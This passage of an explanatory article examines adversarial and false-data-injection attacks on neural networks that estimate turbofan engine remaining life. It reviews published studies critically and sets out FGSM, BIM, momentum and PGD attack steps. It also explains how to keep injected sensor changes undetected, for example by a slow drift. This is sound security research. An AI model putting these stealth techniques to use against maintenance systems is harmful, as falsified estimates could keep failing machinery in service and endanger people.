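# Adversarial attacks on remaining-useful-life models in predictive maintenance

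## How remaining life is estimated from sensor data

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the operating time or number of operating cycles left before a machine can no longer do its job. Predictive maintenance schedules work according to a machine's measured condition instead of a fixed calendar, and an RUL estimate is one of the main figures used to set the schedule. The estimate often comes from a neural network that takes in recent sensor readings, such as temperature, pressure and speed, and outputs a single number.

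An adversarial attack on an RUL model is a small, calculated change to the sensor readings that shifts the model's estimate of remaining life. A machine close to failure may stay in service if the estimate is too high, while an estimate that is too low may send a healthy machine to the workshop unnecessarily. Such attacks became known through image recognition, where changes too small to see can make a model mislabel a picture. Mode and Hoque (2020) applied the technique to RUL models in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*.

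Mode and Hoque describe a set-up in which sensors on the machine send their readings over a network to a nearby computer, the "edge", which prepares the data and runs the trained model. A cloud service retrains the model as new data arrive and sends the updated copy to the edge. An engineer sees the model's output on a display and acts on it.

### The C-MAPSS engines

Training an RUL model requires records of machines that ran until they broke, and such records are scarce. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) notes that operators rarely run a turbofan engine to complete failure because of safety and cost. Much of the research therefore relies on C-MAPSS, a simulated turbofan dataset from NASA. In the simulations that produced it, described in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*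 (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008), each engine starts at a random level of wear, and the air flow and efficiency of its components decline exponentially. The simulated sensors respond to that decline, with added noise.

FD001 is the simplest part of C-MAPSS. According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), it holds 100 training engines, whose records run to failure, and 100 test engines, whose records stop before failure. The task is to predict how many cycles each test engine had left. A cycle is one unit of operation, and the data contain one snapshot of the sensors per cycle. Every engine runs at sea level and develops the same fault, in which the high-pressure compressor degrades. The training engines last 128 to 362 cycles, and the test records cover 31 to 303 cycles.

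This simplicity has long made FD001 popular. In *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, Ramasso and Saxena (2014) found that 22 of the 40 publications they reviewed used it. The simplicity is also a limitation, because a real engine flies at many altitudes and throttle settings, which change its sensor readings. A newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, uses recorded flight profiles to simulate whole flights, with climb, cruise and descent (Cheng and Miao, *CruiseBench*, 2026).

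### From readings to a window

Suppose an FD001 test engine's record stops at cycle 150 and the engine would fail at cycle 200, so its true RUL is 50 cycles. Each row of the record holds three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. Seven of the sensors, including those for fan inlet temperature, fan inlet pressure and demanded fan speed, stay flat or nearly flat for the engine's whole life, so they carry no information about wear. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Attention-LSTM Neural Network of Aircraft Engines* (Dida, Cheriet and Belhadj, 2025) follows the common practice of dropping these seven and keeping the other 14. Those 14 include temperatures and pressures at the compressor outlets, the speeds of the fan and the core, and the flow of coolant air to the turbines.

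Simulated data are complete and evenly spaced, so they need little other cleaning. Field data are messier. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) worked with irregularly timed readings from two types of Nokia device. They interpolated the readings onto an hourly grid, discarded stretches with long gaps, removed faulty values, and set any reading outside the 1st to 99th percentile to the nearer limit. The last step limits gross outliers but leaves small changes within a sensor's usual range unaltered.

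Next comes normalisation. Sensors measure in different units, and a shaft speed in thousands of revolutions per minute would otherwise swamp a ratio in single figures. The usual remedy rescales each sensor separately:

normalised reading = (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum used to scale each sensor's readings come from the training engines. If a temperature channel ran from 1,380 to 1,440 degrees in training, a reading of 1,425 becomes 0.75. Attack studies commonly state the size of a change on this scale, where 0.1 is a tenth of the sensor's range and therefore a different physical amount for every channel. *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (Imbert, Adewumi and Han, 2026) instead subtracts each sensor's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

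The input for each prediction is a window, which contains the most recent readings from all the sensors in use. With a window of 30 cycles, the input for the imaginary engine covers cycles 121 to 150 and holds 30 × 14 = 420 normalised readings. The model's designers choose the window length. Mode and Hoque used 80 cycles for two of their networks and 100 cycles, or 1,400 readings, for the third. During training, the window slides along each record one cycle at a time, and each position yields one example, with the RUL at the window's last cycle as the correct answer. Dida and colleagues obtained 17,731 such examples from the 100 training engines. Because neighbouring 30-cycle windows share 29 cycles, a reading that an attacker alters once remains in the input for the next 29 predictions.

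### Why the target stops at 125 cycles

The correct answers in training are usually not the plain number of cycles left. Most studies cap them:

target = min(125, cycles left)

The imaginary engine has 180 cycles left at cycle 20, but its training target is capped at 125. The target stays at 125 until cycle 75 and then falls by one per cycle, reaching 50 at cycle 150. An engine shows hardly any wear early in its life, so its sensor readings look much the same with 180 cycles left as with 140. A network trained to tell the two apart would mostly be fitting noise. The cap reduces this by concentrating training on later cycles, when the readings change.

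Cheng and Miao trace the practice of capping the targets to work by Heimes in 2008 and by Li and colleagues in 2018. The cap of 125 cycles is a convention, not a property of engines. For N-CMAPSS, Cheng and Miao calculated a separate cap for each part of the data, with values between 28 and 43 cycles in their main setting. Imbert and colleagues found that their model's errors tended to occur at the level of the plateau created by the cap and at the cycle where the decline begins. Because the cap applies to the targets and not to the network's output, an ordinary network can still predict more than 125 cycles, particularly on readings unlike its training data.

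### The networks

Most of the attack experiments concern three kinds of network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the time axis of the window. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a few consecutive cycles, so it responds to a local pattern such as a short rise in temperature.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window one cycle at a time and carries a memory forward. Its central step is

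new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate memory

where the gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current readings and its previous output. They set how much of the past remains and how much of the present enters. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works in a similar way with fewer parameters: a single gate *z* mixes the old state and the new candidate in proportions 1 − *z* and *z*.

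In all three, a final layer reduces the result to one number, the estimated RUL in cycles. Each training step computes the derivative of the squared error on the training windows with respect to each of the network's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The same calculus also gives the derivative of the error with respect to each sensor reading, which many attacks use as their starting point.

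### How accurate the estimates are

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square error (RMSE), here in cycles. One squares each engine's error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √( mean of (predicted RUL − true RUL)² )

Suppose three engines have 20, 60 and 110 cycles left and the model predicts 25, 50 and 120. The errors are +5, −10 and +10. Their squares are 25, 100 and 100, which average 75, so the RMSE is about 8.7 cycles. Two perfect predictions and one error of +15 would give the same RMSE, so the measure does not distinguish several moderate errors from a single large one. It also weights overprediction and underprediction equally, although their consequences are very different. Mean error is even less informative, because positive and negative errors cancel. The model in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction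 with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) has a mean error of only 1.1 cycles on FD001 but an RMSE of 17.5.

The three older network types are still in use in 2026, both as baselines and as components of larger systems. Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, trained an LSTM, a CNN and two hybrids, then fed their four estimates to a set of decision trees that produces the final estimate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, compared deliberately small models, including a transformer, which weighs every cycle in the window against every other. Imbert and colleagues used a temporal convolutional network, whose filters skip over cycles at growing intervals to cover a long history. They trained it on whole engine records rather than on windows.

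Researchers have also used general-purpose models to estimate RUL. In *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Dimidov and Frank (2026) plotted a test engine's readings beside those of similar engines from the training data and prompted Google's Gemini models to estimate the test engine's RUL from the image.

| Model | Study | RMSE on FD001 (cycles) |
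|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | Imbert and colleagues | 9.26 |
| Ensemble of four networks | Hossain and colleagues | 9.99 |
| LSTM with attention | Dida and colleagues | 12.33 |
| LSTM | Hossain and colleagues | 12.93 |
| CNN | Hossain and colleagues | 14.99 |
| LSTM, small | Nguyen and colleagues | 15.54 |
| Transformer, small | Nguyen and colleagues | 16.13 |
| CNN, small | Nguyen and colleagues | 18.70 |
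| Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieved examples | Dimidov and Frank | 22.69 |
| Same average value for every engine | Dimidov and Frank | 41.98 |

A CNN from 2016 had an RMSE of 18.45 on the same engines, so the best error has roughly halved in ten years. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Imbert and colleagues' result is an average over ten training runs with a standard deviation of 0.96, which is larger than the gap to the second-place ensemble. The errors of the two plain LSTMs differ by 2.6 cycles, but the models also differ in window length, size and training time. Ramasso and Saxena complained in 2014 that inconsistent use of the data made many published comparisons invalid, and Cheng and Miao made much the same complaint about N-CMAPSS studies in 2026.

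The same caution applies to the models under attack. Mode and Hoque report RMSEs of 5.83 for their LSTM, 7.92 for their CNN and 5.77 for their GRU before any attack. The GRU's score would put a network from 2020 ahead of everything in the table, but they kept only the 37 test engines with at least 150 cycles of data, reasoning that a longer history makes predictions more accurate. When an attack study reports a percentage rise in RMSE, the baseline depends on which test engines were selected.

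Another recent approach adapts a model pretrained for general time-series forecasting to RUL. El-Ghoussani and colleagues left such a model, Chronos-2, unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it. On one type of Nokia device, with RUL capped at 1,000 days, the average absolute error was 44 days, compared with 88 for a temporal convolutional network trained from scratch. The result is not in the table because the tests used Nokia's data rather than FD001. It suggests that practice may be moving towards large shared models with small networks trained locally on top.

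### What counts as an adversarial example

Write *x* for the true window, *x′* for the altered one and *f* for the model. The difference between the two windows is the perturbation. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single normalised reading. For an RUL model, *x′* is an adversarial example if

- no reading in *x′* differs from the same reading in *x* by more than ε, and
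- *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*) by at least τ cycles, where τ is a threshold that someone has to choose.

Mode and Hoque's formal definition has the first condition but no τ, so the two predictions need only be unequal. That wording comes from classification, where it works well. A model that sorts machines into "healthy" and "faulty" has a boundary between the classes, and an attack succeeds when it pushes an input across the boundary. Success can then be measured as the share of inputs that crossed.

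An RUL model has no such boundary. Its output varies continuously with its input, so almost any change to the readings, including ordinary sensor noise, shifts the estimate by a fraction of a cycle. If any difference in the estimate counted as success, nearly every altered window would be an adversarial example. As ε grows, the largest shift an attacker can achieve grows from a fraction of a cycle to several and then perhaps to dozens, with no natural point at which the attack has succeeded. A sensible threshold τ therefore has to come from outside the model. A shift of 5 cycles is within the usual error of a model with an RMSE of 15, whereas a shift of 40 could change what a maintenance planner does. Two studies with different thresholds can report very different success rates for the same attack.

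Many experiments avoid the choice by reporting the RMSE before and after the attack. However, RMSE measures distance from the true RUL, not from the original estimate. Suppose the imaginary engine has 50 cycles left, the model estimates 57, and an attack lowers the estimate to 43. The prediction has moved by 14 cycles, but the error is still 7 cycles in size, so the RMSE does not change. Results therefore need to include the direction of the shift as well as its size. Overprediction means estimating more remaining life than the machine has, and underprediction means estimating less.

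### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internal parameters to calculate how the estimate responds to each of the 420 readings in a 30-cycle window, then chooses the perturbation accordingly. In the set-up that Mode and Hoque describe, a trained copy of the model is stored on the edge computer near the machine, and anyone who copies the model file has white-box access.

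A black-box attack does not require the model's parameters. The attacker may be able to submit readings and observe the resulting estimates, or may train a substitute model and prepare the perturbation on that. The second approach relies on transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one model also works against another. Mode and Hoque tested it with CNN, LSTM and GRU models trained on the same FD001 data, which favours the attacker. Outside the laboratory, building a good substitute would take run-to-failure records from similar machines, which are scarce for attackers too. With or without the parameters, the attacker must also be able to alter the readings before they enter the model.

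## How readings become corrupted and how large a harmful change is

An intruder could alter a machine's readings at the sensor, on the wired or radio link, in the edge computer that runs the model, or in the data store that keeps past readings for analysis and retraining. Each point requires different access and allows different changes.

### Access along the data path

An intruder can corrupt readings at the sensor by swapping the device, shifting its calibration or disturbing whatever it measures. Mode (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Enabled Industry 4.0 Prognostics*, considers this approach tedious because it requires physical access to the sensors. Attackers can send false signals to some sensors from a distance, however. Mode cites work by Tippenhauer and colleagues in which a forged satellite signal made a GPS receiver report the wrong location. That result does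 not directly apply to a thermometer inside an engine, which does not depend on an outside radio signal.

An intruder on the link between the sensors and the monitoring system can change the readings of many sensors from one place. *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes turbines whose sensors send temperature, vibration and other readings by radio to a local monitoring system. An intruder on that network can mask a real fault or create a false alert. If the intruder has access to the operators' monitoring screen, they can also interfere with alarms and delay the response to a fault.

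An attacker needs a login or malware to alter readings in the edge computer. If the attacker alters them after the cleaning step, outlier removal will not catch the changes. Altering the data store requires database access, and false records there can also corrupt the model when it is next retrained. Mode and Hoque consider cloud services less vulnerable than on-site equipment because commercial providers maintain their own security.

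An attacker's options also depend on when they can reach the readings. In the aircraft system that Mode describes, the aircraft stores the engine's readings on board and sends them to a ground station 20 cycles at a time. An intruder at the ground station can see a complete window and adjust all of its readings together. A device on the aircraft's wiring has to alter each reading as it passes, before the later readings in the window exist, and cannot revise a reading it has already sent.

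Real attacks on industrial equipment are only loose precedents for corrupted sensor readings. In 2017 the Triton malware rewrote code on industrial safety controllers, and operators noticed when some of the controllers entered a failsafe mode and shut processes down. The intrusion reached equipment close to the sensors but changed code rather than readings. Mode lists the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and the attack on Ukraine's grid as cases of false data injection, but neither fits well. The official inquiry into the blackout blamed overgrown trees and failed alarm software, and in Ukraine the intruders opened circuit breakers by remote control.

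### The 2019 alert on aircraft networks

Mode bases both attack scenarios for aircraft engines on *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics*, an alert that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 30 July 2019. A controller area network (CAN) bus is a shared cable on which every connected device broadcasts its messages. Each message has a label identifying its content, such as engine speed, but the basic protocol cannot verify which device sent it, so a receiver accepts a false message that has the right label.

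The cybersecurity company Rapid7 had reported the weakness. According to Zeltwanger, writing for the industry group CAN in Automation, Rapid7 investigated two commercially available avionics systems and showed that someone with physical access to a small aircraft's wiring could send them false data. CISA lists engine telemetry among the readings that an attached device could falsify, along with altitude, airspeed, compass heading and angle of attack. A pilot relying on the instruments could not tell the false values from real ones and could lose control of the aircraft.

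The attack requires unsupervised physical access, so CISA's first recommendation is to restrict access to aircraft. CISA also advises manufacturers to evaluate safeguards the car industry has developed, including message filtering, lists of permitted messages and separation of networks. AIN's *Putting the CAN Bus Hack into Context* (2019) accepts that the weakness is real but calls an attack highly unlikely. Some light aircraft use CAN for avionics, while the Airbus A380 uses it for entertainment systems but not for vital avionics.

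The alert is weaker evidence for attacks on RUL models than the attack studies assume. Rapid7 worked with small aircraft and with values shown to a pilot, whereas C-MAPSS simulates a large turbofan and the target is a maintenance model on the ground. The alert supports the idea that a device on a CAN bus can falsify engine readings, but it does not show that anyone has passed such readings from an airliner's engine into its maintenance records. Mode argues that an attacker with this access might still prefer to target maintenance data over flight instruments, because the aircraft's defences would be more likely to detect a direct attack on its main systems.

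### Ordinary faults and deliberate injection

Sensors also produce wrong readings without any help from an intruder. The common faults differ in how the error behaves over time.

| Cause | What the system records |
|---|---|
| Noise | The true reading plus a random error that changes every cycle |
| Bias | The true reading plus a constant error |
| Drift | The true reading plus an error that grows slowly |
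| Frozen sensor | The same value at every cycle |
| Missing values | Nothing, or a value that the preparation step fills in |
| False data injection | The true reading plus an error that an attacker chooses for each sensor and cycle |

Ramasso and Saxena's *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods* lists high variability from sensor noise among the main difficulties of C-MAPSS. A network trained on noisy readings learns to average out some of the noise. Bias and drift are more dangerous because averaging does not remove them. Drift is a particular problem for an RUL model because wear also appears as a slow change in the readings. A temperature sensor that drifts downwards can hide a rise caused by wear, and a sensor that freezes hides any later change.

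Even without an attack, a biased sensor can have severe consequences. In the first of the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in 2018, false angle-of-attack readings repeatedly triggered software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Investigators traced those readings to a miscalibrated sensor, although Mode repeats a suggestion that a cyberattack might explain the crashes.

In false data injection, unlike in these faults, an attacker chooses the error. Mode writes the altered record of one sensor as *Z* = *X* + *F*, where *X* is the true sequence of readings and *F* is the attacker's addition. To stay hidden, the attacker keeps every value of *Z* between a minimum and a maximum, which Mode assumes the attacker can find in the manufacturer's data sheet. The attacker can also choose when to start and can coordinate changes to several sensors, whereas independent sensors seldom fail together by chance.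 But an engineer looking at only one sensor cannot tell a constant offset that an attacker added from a calibration error.

### False data injection on C-MAPSS

Mode, Prasad Calyam and Khaza Anuarul Hoque were among the early researchers to test injection against RUL models, in 2019, and Mode describes the test at length in the thesis. They attacked an LSTM, a GRU and a CNN trained on FD001 data. They assumed that an attacker could reach only three of the 21 sensors: those measuring the outlet temperatures of the low-pressure compressor and the low-pressure turbine, and the outlet pressure of the high-pressure compressor.

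The tests used 37 engines with long records. The attack began after cycle 130, taken as the average point at which wear becomes noticeable. The continuous version lasted until the end of the record, and the interim version lasted 20 cycles. Each version was tested with two kinds of false data. "Random" injection changed a reading by 0.01% to 0.05%, and "biased" injection changed every reading by 0.02%.

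| RMSE in cycles | CNN | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.50 | 6.09 | 5.36 |
| Interim, biased | 31.46 | 20.04 | 17.64 |
| Interim, random | 46.91 | 21.80 | 19.30 |
| Continuous, biased | 85.07 | 38.07 | 35.38 |
| Continuous, random | 139.15 | 49.13 | 43.80 |

The CNN performed worst by a wide margin. Mode calls the GRU the most resilient, and its errors are the smallest in every row. But the GRU and the LSTM are equally vulnerable relative to their errors without an attack, because continuous random injection multiplies both models' errors by about eight.

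Random injection did more damage than a constant offset in every case. If the random changes were all upward and spread evenly between 0.01% and 0.05%, they averaged 0.03%, which is 1.5 times the constant 0.02%. This larger average could account for much of the difference in damage, so the results do not show that irregular errors are worse than steady ones.

The interim attack did less harm partly because the altered readings eventually leave the 80-cycle window that the LSTM and GRU receive. For an engine whose record reaches cycle 230, the final window starts after the altered readings, and the estimate returns to normal. But when Mode followed one engine from cycle to cycle, the effect of a 20-cycle injection took more than 45 cycles to disappear.

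Under continuous injection, the models also overestimated that engine's RUL, and an RMSE does not indicate whether estimates are too high or too low. The GRU and LSTM estimates jumped to around 200 cycles while the true RUL was falling below 100, so an engineer could conclude that the engine was healthy and postpone maintenance. The CNN's estimate jumped above its value at the start of the engine's life, which an engineer would be more likely to recognise as a fault in the engine or in the prediction system.

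Mode also compared GRUs with windows of 60, 70, 80 and 90 cycles. Without an attack, the 80-cycle version was the most accurate, with an RMSE of 5.36, compared with 6.89 for the 70-cycle version. But continuous and interim injection both affected the 70-cycle version least. Selecting a model for its accuracy on clean data can therefore make predictions more vulnerable to these attacks.

### False wind speeds at a turbine

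In a more recent test, Tusher and colleagues used 11 months of records, taken every ten minutes, from a working 3-megawatt offshore wind turbine near southern Ireland. Their models predict whether a fault will be present 30 minutes later rather than estimating RUL, so an attack can cause a missed fault or a false alert but not an error measured in cycles.

The researchers falsified the wind-speed readings. A "scaling" attack multiplied five consecutive readings by 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, and a "pulse" attack did the same to single readings. Each affected 40% of the test data when used alone. A wind of 10 metres per second would appear as 14, 16 or 18, a far larger change than the fractions of a percent that Mode reports.

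The researchers measured recall, the share of coming faults that a model detects. Under the strongest pulse attack, an LSTM's recall fell from 94% to 80%, so it missed one fault in five. Recall fell less for two models that combine many decision trees, from nearly 100% to 93% for random forest and to 96% for XGBoost. Scaling attacks of the same strength lowered the LSTM's accuracy by almost the same amount as pulse attacks lowered its recall, also to 80%. XGBoost's performance barely dropped once the researchers had also trained it on altered readings.

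These percentages do not translate directly into missed faults on a working turbine, because only 1.1% of the original records preceded a fault and the researchers generated more fault examples until the two classes were equal in size. The result is still useful for comparing models. An LSTM was more robust than Mode's CNN, but the LSTM here was the weakest of the three models, so the ranking from one experiment is little evidence of how an LSTM will compare with other kinds of model.

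### Converting ε into degrees

On a normalised scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget ε converts to physical units as follows:

largest physical change = ε × (sensor's maximum − sensor's minimum)

Here ε is a fraction of the range a sensor covers in the training data, not of the range the instrument can measure. Sensor 2 in FD001, for example, records the temperature at the outlet of the low-pressure compressor. NASA's data give it in degrees Rankine, which are the same size as Fahrenheit degrees but start from absolute zero. Across all 100 training engines, from first cycle to failure, it ranges from 641.21 to 644.53, a span of 3.32 degrees. An ε of 0.01 therefore allows a change of 0.033 degrees, and an ε of 0.3 allows 1.0 degree, or just over half a degree Celsius.

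The table adds the same conversion for four other sensors.

| FD001 sensor | Range in training data | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.3 as share of average reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure compressor outlet temperature | 3.32 °R | 0.033 °R | 1.0 °R | 0.15% |
| High-pressure compressor outlet temperature | 45.87 °R | 0.46 °R | 13.8 °R | 0.87% |
| Low-pressure turbine outlet temperature | 59.24 °R | 0.59 °R | 17.8 °R | 1.26% |
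| High-pressure compressor outlet pressure | 6.21 psia | 0.062 psia | 1.9 psia | 0.34% |
| Core speed | 222.9 rpm | 2.2 rpm | 67 rpm | 0.74% |

An RUL model receives only a reading's position within the sensor's span, so the relevant measure of a change is its size relative to noise and wear. For sensor 2, which has a span of 3.32 degrees, an ε of 0.3 would make a display show 641.7 degrees instead of 642.7, a difference that looks negligible beside the absolute reading.

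The noise can be estimated from the start of an engine's life, when wear is slight. Over the first 50 cycles of training engine 1, sensor 2 averages 642.31 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.30. An ε of 0.01 is about a tenth of that standard deviation, and an ε of 0.3 is more than three times it.

Wear raises this temperature. Training engine 100 averages 643.51 degrees over its last five cycles, 1.2 degrees above engine 1's early average. The comparison is rough because the two engines began with different amounts of wear, but it shows that a 1.0-degree change can cancel roughly four-fifths of this sensor's signal. Subtracting 1.0 degree from engine 100's final readings lowers their average to 642.51, which would be plausible for an engine early in its life.

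If readings are instead scaled by standard deviation, which is 0.50 degrees for sensor 2 over all the training data, an ε of 0.3 allows a change of only 0.15 degrees. FD001 engines all run at sea level, which keeps the sensor ranges narrow. In data from many altitudes, a sensor's overall range is wider, so the same ε allows a larger physical change unless the researchers normalise each condition separately.

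### A problem with the 2019 percentages

The conversion also casts doubt on the change sizes in the 2019 injection study. A 0.05% change in sensor 2 is 0.32 degrees, which is an ε of about 0.1 and roughly one standard deviation of the sensor's noise. For the turbine outlet temperature, a 0.05% change is an ε of only 0.012. Without an attack, all three networks had RMSEs below 8 cycles despite noise on this scale. It is hard to see how changes this small in three sensors could raise the CNN's RMSE to 139.

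A later result adds to the doubt. Mode and Hoque altered the normalised readings by up to 0.3, calculating the direction of each change to increase the error. Their stronger attack raised the RMSE to about 39 cycles for the CNN and about 32 for both the LSTM and the GRU. The 2019 figures for continuous random injection are higher for all three networks, even though the stated changes are smaller, affect fewer sensors and are not calculated to increase the error.

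One possible explanation is that the 2019 values were fractions, not percentages. A change of 0.01 as a fraction is 1%, which for sensor 2 means 6.4 degrees, nearly twice the sensor's range. Changes of that size could produce very large errors, but a simple check against past readings would catch the false values. Until someone repeats the experiment with the changes stated in physical units, its results are better evidence that false readings can raise an RUL estimate than of how small the changes can be.

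### Whether a change of 0.3 is stealthy

Mode and Hoque chose an ε of 0.3 to make their changes stealthy, and illustrated them on sensor 2 of one test engine. They argue that such changes often stay within the sensor's normal limits and are therefore hard for common detection methods to catch. This is true of a check that only compares each reading with fixed limits, because moving a worn engine's readings towards healthy values brings them closer to the middle of the range. The same check can catch larger changes. Mode and Hoque also tested an ε of 1.2, which is 4.0 degrees on sensor 2, and a change of the full 4.0 degrees takes any reading outside the range seen in training.

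A single jump of 1.0 degree is not suspicious, because Engine 1's unaltered record contains two jumps at least that large between neighbouring cycles in its first 50 cycles. A sustained shift is much easier to notice. If the noise is independent from one cycle to the next, the average of 30 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.055 degrees (0.30 / √30), and a constant shift of 1.0 degree is about 18 times that. An ε of 0.01 shifts the average by 0.033 degrees, which is less than one standard deviation, and remains hidden.

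An attack can avoid a steady shift by raising some readings and lowering others, but this may produce jumps of up to 2.0 degrees. Differences between neighbouring readings normally have a standard deviation of about 0.4 degrees, so repeated jumps of that size would also stand out. An attack with an ε of 0.3 is therefore hard to detect with fixed limits, but much easier to detect with a check that compares each reading with the ones before it.

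A gradual change would be harder to detect. Suppose an attacker lowers sensor 2's reading by an additional 0.01 degrees each cycle for 100 cycles. By the end, the reading is 1.0 degree too low, which cancels most of the rise from wear. The normal noise remains and there is no large jump, so nothing in that sensor's record would look wrong. The attacker would need access for all 100 cycles, or one chance to rewrite the stored history, and would have to adjust the other sensors' readings to match.

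## Attacks that follow the model's gradient

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how to alter every sensor's readings together, instead of guessing a plausible offset for each sensor. The calculation uses the gradient, which is a list of derivatives, one for each reading in the window. Each derivative is the rate at which the estimated RUL changes as that reading changes, in cycles per normalised unit. If the derivative is −40, raising the reading by 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 0.4 cycles.

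An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute all these derivatives in one backward pass through the network, using the same calculus used in training. Without the parameters, the attacker would have to change each reading separately and record the new estimate, which takes over a thousand trials for a single window.

The signs of the derivatives often make physical sense. For example, the temperature at a compressor outlet rises with wear, so a higher reading tends to lower the estimate of remaining life. Their sizes are harder to predict. Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, attacked an LSTM trained on FD001 and found that its sensitivity to one sensor could vary from cycle to cycle within a window. They could not give a general rule for which sensors matter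 most, though an attacker who has the gradient does not need one.

### How small changes add up

A window of 80 cycles from 14 sensors holds 1,120 readings, each scaled so that its sensor's range is 1 unit. If the model is linear and the derivative for every reading is 1 cycle per unit, moving any one reading across its sensor's entire range changes the estimate by only 1 cycle.

With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.01, altering one reading shifts the estimate by 0.01 cycles. Raising all 1,120 readings by 0.01 shifts it by 1,120 × 0.01 = 11.2 cycles. If each reading moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √1,120 × 0.01, or about 0.33 cycles. The aligned changes have over 33 times the effect of random changes of the same size.

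In a real model some derivatives are negative, so the attacker lowers those readings and raises the others. For a linear model,

largest possible shift = ε × (sum of the sizes of all the derivatives)

This arithmetic explains how a network can tolerate ordinary sensor noise and still fail under an attack no larger than that noise. Longer windows widen the gap, because the effect of changes aligned with the gradient grows with the number of readings, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

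The linear approximation holds only for small changes. At ε = 0.3, the same sum gives a shift of 336 cycles, nearly the whole life of the longest-lived FD001 training engine. Real networks stop responding linearly long before that. The gates in an LSTM or GRU level off as they approach 0 or 1, so further changes to the readings have little effect on them. A derivative can also change sign as the readings move, so a large step in the original direction may undo some of the shift.

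### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the aligned change in a single step. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised it for image classifiers in 2014. Mode and Hoque adapted it to RUL models by using the squared error as the quantity to increase:

*x′* = *x* + ε × sign(∇*J*), where *J* = (*f*(*x*) − *y*)²

Here *y* is the correct RUL for the window, and ∇*J* lists the derivatives of the squared error with respect to the readings. The sign function turns each derivative into +1, −1 or 0. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves each reading by the full ε, whatever the size of its derivative. Ignoring the sizes doesn't weaken the attack on a linear model, because the budget limits each reading separately and moving even an insensitive reading changes the prediction a little.

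The squared error has a side effect that the formula does not make obvious. By the chain rule,

∇*J* = 2 × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) × ∇*f*

The factor in front of ∇*f* is the same for every reading, so it either keeps all the signs or reverses all of them. For a given window, FGSM can therefore produce only one perturbation or its negative. If an engine has 50 cycles left, FGSM raises an estimate of 57 and lowers an estimate of 43. The method enlarges the model's existing error, and the attacker does not choose the direction.

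The formula also requires the true RUL, which researchers have for a test engine but nobody has for an engine in service. If an attacker uses the model's own estimate as *y*, then *f*(*x*) − *y* is zero, so every derivative of *J* is zero and FGSM changes nothing. Mode and Hoque use the same symbol for the true RUL and the model's prediction, but they presumably used the true RUL in their FGSM attack, since it produced large errors.

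### Repeating the step

The basic iterative method (BIM) divides the change into many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Starting from the true window, it repeats

*x′* ← clip(*x′* + α × sign(∇*J*(*x′*)))

where α is the step size and "clip" returns any reading that has moved more than ε from its true value to the edge of the allowed range. Mode and Hoque used 100 steps of 0.003 for a budget of 0.3. They attribute BIM's strength to the small size of its steps, but small steps help mainly because the attack can change direction when the gradient does.

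With these settings the clipping never takes effect, because 100 steps of 0.003 add up to exactly the budget of 0.3. A reading moves by the full 0.3 only if its derivative keeps the same sign throughout, and each step in the opposite direction leaves it another 0.006 short. This explains why Mode and Hoque's BIM signals lie closer to the originals than their FGSM signals, in which almost every reading moves by the full 0.3.

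The momentum iterative method (MIM) reduces the back-and-forth movement by keeping a running total of past gradients:

*g* ← μ × *g* + ∇*J* / (sum of the sizes of the derivatives in ∇*J*)

It then steps by α in the direction of the sign of *g* instead of that of the latest gradient. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. *STEWART* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2022) used μ = 1, so they do not fade. If one reading's derivative flips between positive and negative, the positive and negative values largely cancel in the total, and the reading keeps moving in its prevailing direction.

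Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget. With random restarts, it works as follows:

1. Add a random change between −ε and ε to each reading.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered window.
3. Move each reading by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any reading that has moved more than ε from its true value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
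6. Return to step 1 with new random changes, and keep the window with the largest error from all the attempts.

Restarts help because an iterative attack can reach a point where no small change increases the error, even though a much larger error is possible elsewhere within the budget. They also multiply the computation. FGSM needs one gradient calculation per window and 100-step BIM needs 100, while PGD with 30 restarts of 100 steps needs 3,000, which is still a modest amount of computing for networks this small.

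### Choosing the direction of the error

Zhou and colleagues distinguished three objectives an attacker might have. Each replaces *J* with a different quantity to maximise, but the steps of the attack stay the same.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
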